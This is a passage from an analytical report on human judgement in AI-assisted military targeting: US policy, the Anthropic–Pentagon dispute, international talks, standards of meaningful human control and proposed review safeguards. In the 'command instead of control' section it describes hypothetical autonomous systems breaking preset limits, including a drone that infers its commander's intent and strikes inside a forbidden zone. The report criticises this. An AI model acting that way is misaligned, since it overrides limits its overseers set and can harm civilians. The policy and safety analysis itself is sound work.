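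Maven's users must also follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the targeting manuals. Since 2020 the Pentagon has had ethical principles for all its AI, which call for systems that are traceable, reliable and governable. Putting these principles into practice takes staff, but *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office set up to oversee responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October GAO report, which found that AI projects, including some for recognising targets, don't always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely.

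### The January strategy and the overdue revision

The Pentagon changed its priorities in January 2026 with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, which, as Oliverio describes it, calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning staff work to suit what current models can do. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements that don't come from statute, including those in Directive 3000.09. There is no public evidence that the board has waived any part of the directive, but a rule that the defence secretary can change or set aside is a weaker protection than a law.

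President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". It also replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The guidance had directly covered one use of decision-support software, by forbidding the military to rely on AI for casualty estimates before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

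The 90 days ended in early September. On 16 September Oliverio was still citing the 2023 directive as the rule in force, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that a 2023 law gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive and explain it. A later law requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

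People who know the directive disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Horowitz, now outside government, was less worried, expecting the military to want weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect testing but a weaker reason to expect careful identification of targets, because a missile can work as designed and still destroy the wrong lorry.

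### What Congress is considering

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central register would collect failures and near misses, and no AI could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

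The record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these for establishing responsibility, because investigators could see which file had produced a label and whether anyone had opened it. The register could also reveal errors that repeat across units. But both need people to run them. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the systems work against a real enemy, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

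The draft might also cover more than weapons. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would seem to apply to Maven's recommendations. But the draft does not explain what that judgement would involve, so a force that gave each approver 86 seconds could still argue that it complied.

Both parties on the committee accepted this language. Much of it came from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and part came from one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's aim was to keep authority over lethal force with people, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from choosing targets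 for nuclear weapons. None of this had become law by early December.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's contract can also limit how the military uses its software. Anthropic's contract barred the US military from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a timeline, drawn from court papers, in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

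On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then the war with Iran had begun, and Claude was part of Maven when US forces struck their first 1,000 targets. Anthropic's two limits didn't prevent this use, because people formally approved the strikes. The company distinguished weapons that attack by themselves from software that advises, much as Directive 3000.09 does.

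On weapons, Amodei mainly argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, but that a supplier shouldn't decide such things. In a post cited in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in a statement from the institute that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

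Thayer's argument is persuasive where a supplier could switch off or secretly alter software during a war. A written limit on use is different because it lets the supplier sue for breach of contract but doesn't enable it to switch off the software. Under "any lawful use", however, the only limits are those in law and policy, and US law and policy already allow autonomous weapons that pass review. Anyone who wants a stricter limit would have to get it from Congress or the Pentagon, which is arguably where such decisions belong, though neither has made such a decision.

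The courts have ruled mostly on procurement law and free speech, and have reached opposite results on two parallel designations:

- **California.** In late August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic has no way into Claude once the model is running on a national security system, and relied mainly on its loss of trust in the company.
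- **Washington.** The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused in April to suspend the second designation. It was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

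These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company that can't reach an installed model could still change the next version before delivering it. The Pentagon may therefore keep excluding Claude for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

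Klare reports that OpenAI is among the companies that took over Anthropic's work. OpenAI published part of its agreement, which accepts all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause cites the directive by its 2023 date. OpenAI says this keeps the 2023 standard in place even if the Pentagon loosens its policy, but that standard still depends on the undefined word "appropriate".

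### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments use similar words but apply them to different things. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of these standards in an article on command responsibility.

| | Standard | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapons with autonomous functions |
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight" | AI throughout defence |
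| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI in defence generally |
| China | Human control, with the ability to stop the weapon | Mainly weapons |

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and opposes weapons that attack without that involvement. Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, turns the policy into instructions for the people who build, buy and use AI. These instructions aren't limited to weapons, so they should also apply to the software in Britain's digital targeting web. The British rules are therefore broader than Directive 3000.09, but like the directive, they don't set a minimum for what counts as "appropriate".

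NATO adopted its principles for the use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles require members to be able to trace how an AI system reached its output and to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A NATO officer who doubts a label in the alliance's version of Maven could cite them when asking where the label came from. But NATO cannot punish a member that ignores the principles, and each country's forces remain under national rules.

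China publicly supports banning only a very small group of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" weapons with five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. A working recall signal would exempt the armed drone on the coast from the ban, even if nobody ever looked at its target. In its 2021 position paper on military AI more broadly, China asks states to keep weapons under human control and respect the laws of war, but outsiders have no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or GAO's audits to check whether China does so itself.

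### The decision in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the experts' draft text was good enough to begin negotiations. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

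On 21 November, countries at UN talks on "killer robots" agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, ABC News reports.

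Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen either positively or negatively. Campaigners mostly saw it negatively. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of strict rules took that route before, for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either.

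Decision-support systems are mostly outside these talks. The experts' draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening in those tasks. Maven doesn't fit that description because a person approves each strike. Israel's Gospel and Lavender don't fit it either, however short the human check. A treaty that used this description could give armies a reason to keep a quick human approval step, since one click might put a system outside the rules.

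In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirms that international law applies to AI throughout its life cycle, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. The resolution creates no new duties for commanders, but it gives states a place to discuss software that the Geneva talks leave out.

### The Red Cross and REAIM

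The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. These limits are close to the settings a commander would choose for the drone on the coast. The main difference is that no commander could relax the outer limits set by a treaty.

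The organisation has not proposed a similar ban on decision-support systems. It argues that they should help people make legal judgements without replacing them, and that commanders need enough time and information to question the software's output. It also notes that they could reduce civilian harm, for example by finding civilian buildings that staff have missed. A force could follow this advice without a treaty by slowing its approvals when the enemy's actions do not set the deadline.

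The main international meetings to cover decision support as well as weapons are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a general call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed *Blueprint for Action*, but China did not. The blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI and for measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

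At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of these documents is binding, so the two countries' decision not to endorse the list has little immediate legal effect. But the United States had signed both earlier texts. It withheld its support this time within weeks of adopting the "AI-first" strategy and shortly before it used Maven to choose targets in Iran.

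## Competing standards for enough judgement, and ways to meet them

Official rules leave others to say what "appropriate" or "meaningful" requires. People who agree that humans should keep some control often disagree about what makes it meaningful (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). This is partly because they want humans involved for different reasons. Davidovic notes that some want to trace every bad outcome back to a human, while others think only humans can apply the laws of war.

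Three versions of the strike on the coast show where the main standards disagree:

- **The watched launcher.** Analysts have followed the vehicle since dawn and saw its crew load missiles. The commander approves the strike in 20 seconds.
- **The old file.** The commander spends 15 minutes reading everything and consulting a lawyer. But the identification rests on a three-year-old report and two programs that learned from the same pictures.
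- **The searching drone.** Jamming has cut the video link. An armed drone may search 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes, must stay 200 metres from the houses and may attack once. In tests, its software wrongly matched 1 vehicle in 10,000. If it examines 30 vehicles, the chance of a false match is about 0.3 per cent.

### Control over each attack

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. The group wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, go further and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Their best argument is that conditions at the target change, and only someone looking just before the attack can see, for example,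 a family walking back to their home.

This rule forbids the searching drone, however accurate it is. It handles the old file less well, because a person did decide just before the attack, and took a long time to do so. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that putting a person in the process doesn't make that person effective.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a different test from the philosophy of free will. On one influential theory, people are responsible for an act if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons against it, and if that process is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper turns these requirements into two conditions for a weapon together with the people and software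 around it.

Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. They apply Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to the facts. If there were children at the target, the system would report them, and if there were none, it would not. The system must be right about the actual scene and must also be one that would have been right if the scene had been different. They describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A program that recognises launchers by their netting has the same fault, so it could be right about the vehicle on the coast and still fail the test.

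The system must also respond to the commander's reasons. If the commander would call off the strike on learning that children are present, that information has to change what the weapon does.

Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that their program confuses pipe lorries with launchers, but assume the commander will deal with it. If the commander accepts responsibility but has never heard of the problem, nobody meets both parts of the condition.

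The watched launcher case meets these two conditions despite the 20 seconds. The old file case doesn't, because spending 15 minutes reading the file doesn't make the identification depend on what is under the netting. The searching drone case could meet them, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a human decision close to the strike, but in 2018 they doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough.

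It also matters which reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains a distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones, and warns that a system can follow the close ones perfectly without following the distant ones. For example, if a commander orders a drone to hit launchers to protect ships, a drone that destroys a launcher after the ships have left has followed the order but not the commander's reason for giving it.

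Meaningful control in this sense doesn't guarantee a lawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can have such control while knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They also leave open how reliable the tracking must be. An officer can't see what a program would have done in a different scene, so somebody has to test it in many scenes beforehand.

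### Judgement spread over an organisation

Merel Ekelhof thinks people in the debate focus on the wrong person. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a guest post on the ICRC's law blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a folder with the target's description and coordinates, a collateral damage estimate and a recommended weapon. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not see the compound, gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

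Article 36 has said that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense. A routine mission in a crewed aircraft might fail that standard. Ekelhof argues that the useful question is whether the military organisation controls the mission's critical decisions, since analysts, lawyers and commanders made most of them before take-off. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* likewise considers the developers of an autonomous weapon and the planner who authorised its use, and Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer".

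Ekelhof is right about how armed forces work, and the watched launcher shows why this matters, because the analysts made the important judgement there. But an organisation can spread a decision so widely that everyone assumes somebody else checked. Many people handled the Minab target, yet the wrong label went uncorrected. Ekelhof accepts that meaningful human control can help set a threshold if it applies to the whole process. A workable version would name the person who checked each fact the strike depends on. For the old file, there was nobody to name who had recently checked what the vehicle was.

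### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed giving instructions to weapons in advance, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues instead start from *mission command*, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and letting them decide how.

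Their best argument is that direct control needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and attention, which a commander may not have. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they don't constantly supervise.

Their worked example is a fictional rescue, not a strike. A commander asks a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one with some tree cover. If a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must report this and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

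A good human driver would probably do the same. But suppose the searching drone finds a launcher 150 metres from the houses, inside the forbidden circle, and can't reach its commander. It might infer that the commander's main aim was to protect the ships, and strike. Approval afterwards would not help anyone harmed in the houses. For strikes, the idea therefore needs some limits that the machine can never relax, whatever it infers about the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues call for ethical guardrails and certified bounds, but their example treats breaking a limit as a success.

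They concede that mutual trust, a central part of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines. Their standard also barely addresses the problem of the old file, since a commander can state a clear aim, accept full responsibility and still attack the wrong vehicle.

### Judging by results

Some people think the number of wrongful deaths matters more than who or what made the decision. The *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct information from their equipment. If software would kill fewer civilians working alone than with a human reviewer, requiring the reviewer means more civilians die. Wood and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fritz that defends deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions.

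An earlier example shows what the argument depends on. A reviewer looked at 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and stopped 30 wrong strikes and 95 right ones. Suppose each wrong strike would have killed one lorry driver, and each launcher that escapes goes on to kill 0.2 people on average. The review saves 30 lives and costs

95 × 0.2 = 19.

If each escaped launcher kills 0.5 people, the review leads to about 48 deaths and prevents the same 30. The break-even point is about 0.32 deaths per launcher, and nobody on the coast could estimate that rate so precisely. The two groups also differ in law, because the enemy may attack sailors on a warship but not a civilian driver.

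Good past results may not carry over to a new place, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that AI handles information at a speed and scale no human team can match, but warns that no one can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions they were trained in. *From Reliability to Fit* argues that when AI predicts what an enemy will do or recommends actions, a reliable model isn't enough, and the people and machines have to adapt together as conditions change. A test of results should therefore cover the whole team of people and machines.

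If a strike relies on the old file and the vehicle turns out to be a launcher, the strike succeeded by luck, so a single result proves little. Someone who cares about results should ask how often strikes on such evidence hit the wrong vehicle. Armed forces seldom publish that rate and may not know it.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Standard | Watched launcher | Old file | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
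| A human decision just before each attack | Acceptable if the commander knows what the analysts saw | Acceptable in form only | Unacceptable |
| Tracking and tracing | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable if the software tracks the right things and somebody responsible knows how it fails |
| Control by the whole organisation | Acceptable | Unacceptable unless somebody checks the vehicle again | Acceptable if testing and planning were sound |
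| Human command | Acceptable | Unclear | Acceptable if the drone can't relax its limits |
| Results | Acceptable | Unacceptable if such files are often wrong | Acceptable if the 0.3 per cent holds outside the tests |

The 20-second approval can meet every standard, so the time an officer spends on a strike is by itself a poor measure of judgement. Time matters when the officer still has something to find out.

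The sharpest disagreement is over the searching drone. Requiring a human decision before each attack seems too strict for such a short search with such a low error rate. But an inspector can find out whether somebody approved a strike much more easily than they can check the other standards, which depend on tests and records that outsiders rarely see. A government that wants a treaty may reasonably prefer a cruder rule that others can verify.

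### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results of an Ipsos survey from January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite pictures to an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

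In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system had the least support. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China and Taiwan, where support was higher overall. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation, so views varied far more within countries than between them.

The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together, though it did predict lower support for the autonomous defence system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared facing an enemy who had it. Jungherr and colleagues can't tell from one survey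 whether that is the reason.

Respondents therefore saw a large difference between software that advises and software that kills by itself, much as US policy does. But the survey didn't ask how long a reviewer should have, or whether approval counts if the reviewer never saw the video. Someone who supports AI that suggests targets may be imagining a far more careful check than some officers can make. The autonomous system in the question was also defensive, so a drone that searches for targets to attack might have got even less support.

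### Chapa's three tests

Joseph Chapa is a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. He offered a more practical way to decide where people are needed. The table applies the three questions from his September testimony to software from the coastal example.

| Software | Does it rely on statistics? | How might it fail here? | Can someone audit it? |
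|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's time limit | No | The clock is wrong | Yes, easily |
| Weapon-pairing formula | Not in its arithmetic, though its inputs are estimates | Somebody entered the wrong value for the target | Yes, if the inputs are on record |
| Recognition program | Yes | It labels pipes under netting a launcher | Partly, by running the same picture again |
| Language-model agent with a memory | Yes | It reads "clear of the houses" too loosely | Only if the log keeps its memory and instructions |

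According to Oliverio, Chapa added that it can be hard to reconstruct how the more complex statistical systems reached a recommendation. The time limit therefore needs little supervision during a strike. The recognition program needs a person to look at the original picture, and the agent also needs limits that it can't reinterpret. This fits Wood and colleagues' advice to judge particular systems instead of "AI" in general.

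### Dates on the screen, and holds that stop the strike

The easiest improvement is to show where each claim came from and how old it is. Beside the word "launcher", the screen could show "type from one drone image, 2 minutes old; road use from a file, 3 years old; both programs trained on the same pictures". At ten seconds each, reading these notes for 1,000 targets would take less than three hours.

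Some evidence suggests that people use such information. The West Point cadets relied more on advisers that had been extensively tested. But commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the war with Iran, so a warning may not be enough when a deadline is close.

An automatic *hold* disables the approval button until a named analyst has looked at recent evidence about the target. By the earlier estimate, 25 analysts could check 1,000 fixed targets in two ten-hour days, a delay that seldom matters for a building. But if the vehicle is a launcher, a half-hour hold would give it time to escape, so for moving targets the hold should end as soon as somebody checks the live video. A senior officer could be allowed to override the hold, with their name and reason recorded.

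No published trial shows how many wrong strikes such a hold would prevent. The case for it comes from Minab, where a recent image would probably have revealed the school. The hold's main weakness is that a hurried analyst can clear it as carelessly as a commander can dismiss a warning.

### Second checks and written reasons

A second check helps most if the second analyst sees the raw video without the software's label or the first analyst's opinion. Two people who look at the same label may do no better than one. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong automated directions as often as people working alone.

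A second reviewer also stops more of the right strikes. If either reviewer can block a strike and each rejects 10 per cent of the right ones, together they stop about 180 of the 950, compared with 95 for one reviewer. It would be better for a disagreement to trigger a third look than an automatic refusal.

If the two reviewers work one after the other, the second reviewer's 2-minute check lowers the rocket battery's chance of destroying the vehicle from 56 to 49 per cent. If they work at the same time, the second check need not delay the strike, but checking 1,000 targets takes an extra 33 hours of staff time.

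Another measure is to make the approver write a reason before approving, ideally before the software's label appears. "I can see a launch tube" is a reason that somebody can check later, while "system match 80 per cent" shows that the approver added nothing. In a separate experiment, Skitka's group found that people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors, which indirectly supports the idea. Writing for 20 seconds would use almost a quarter of the 86 seconds available at the pace of the Iran war.

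Tired officers might soon paste in the same sentence every time. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that organisations turn principles into prompts and checklists that may only "demonstrate control on paper".

### Planting errors and limiting the workload

Commanders could plant mistakes to measure how well reviewers catch them. Airport security services already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A targeting cell could add old footage of a lorry carrying pipes to the queue, label it "launcher", and record whether the reviewer objects.

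A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. The planted errors must also resemble real mistakes, or the test will measure the wrong skill.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example with 10 real errors in 1,000 recommendations, fewer than 6 per cent of a reviewer's objections were justified. Adding 20 planted errors, caught at the same rate, raises that to about 15 per cent, so objecting seems less pointless. Reviewing those 20 cases at 86 seconds each takes 29 minutes. However, a fake target might reach a real rocket battery. The test is safest in exercises, and in a live system the planted cases would need a separate block that makes it impossible to send an order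 based on them.

An hourly cap on targets per reviewer protects the time for each decision. At six an hour, each target gets ten minutes, and 1,000 targets need 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. With 15 shifts available, the force could review 720 targets that day, leaving 280 for the next. Of the measures, this one most clearly slows a campaign, unless commanders add staff. They might also evade the cap by reclassifying doubtful targets as "already vetted". Missile defence would need an exemption, since a ship 100 seconds from being hit can't wait for a free reviewer.

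There is little evidence for any particular cap. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that nobody can examine a video in 3.6 seconds, but not whether five minutes would work as well as ten.

### Logs and training

A useful log records which files the officer opened and for how long, which version of the software was running, and what it displayed. Recording this adds almost no time to the strike, but investigators later have to spend time establishing what a sample of the targets really were. At four hours each, 50 targets would take 200 hours.

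Logs help correct errors only if somebody acts on them, and they can mislead. For example, a log may record that a video was open on an officer's screen even though the officer was looking elsewhere. Longo also warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation spells out who is responsible for what. In the coastal example, if the log recorded only the approval, the commander would appear to be at fault. A fairer log would also record who set the 75 per cent threshold and who chose training pictures without pipe lorries.

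Chapa called for more education about AI across the military, with specialised training for people who work with targeting. The West Point results give this idea some support. In Skitka's crew experiment, training about automation bias made people follow wrong advice less often but didn't help them notice problems the automation had missed. A short general course could even backfire, as the nine-country aircraft test suggested. Practice on footage from the place where the force will fight, including the software's known mistakes, would probably be more useful. It takes staff away from other work for days but adds no time to the strike itself.

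For the vehicle on the coast, reading the dates, waiting two minutes for a second analyst and writing a reason would take about two and a half minutes. That delay alone would lower the rocket battery's chance of success from 56 to about 47 per cent, but sending the order as data instead of by voice would save slightly more time than the checks take.
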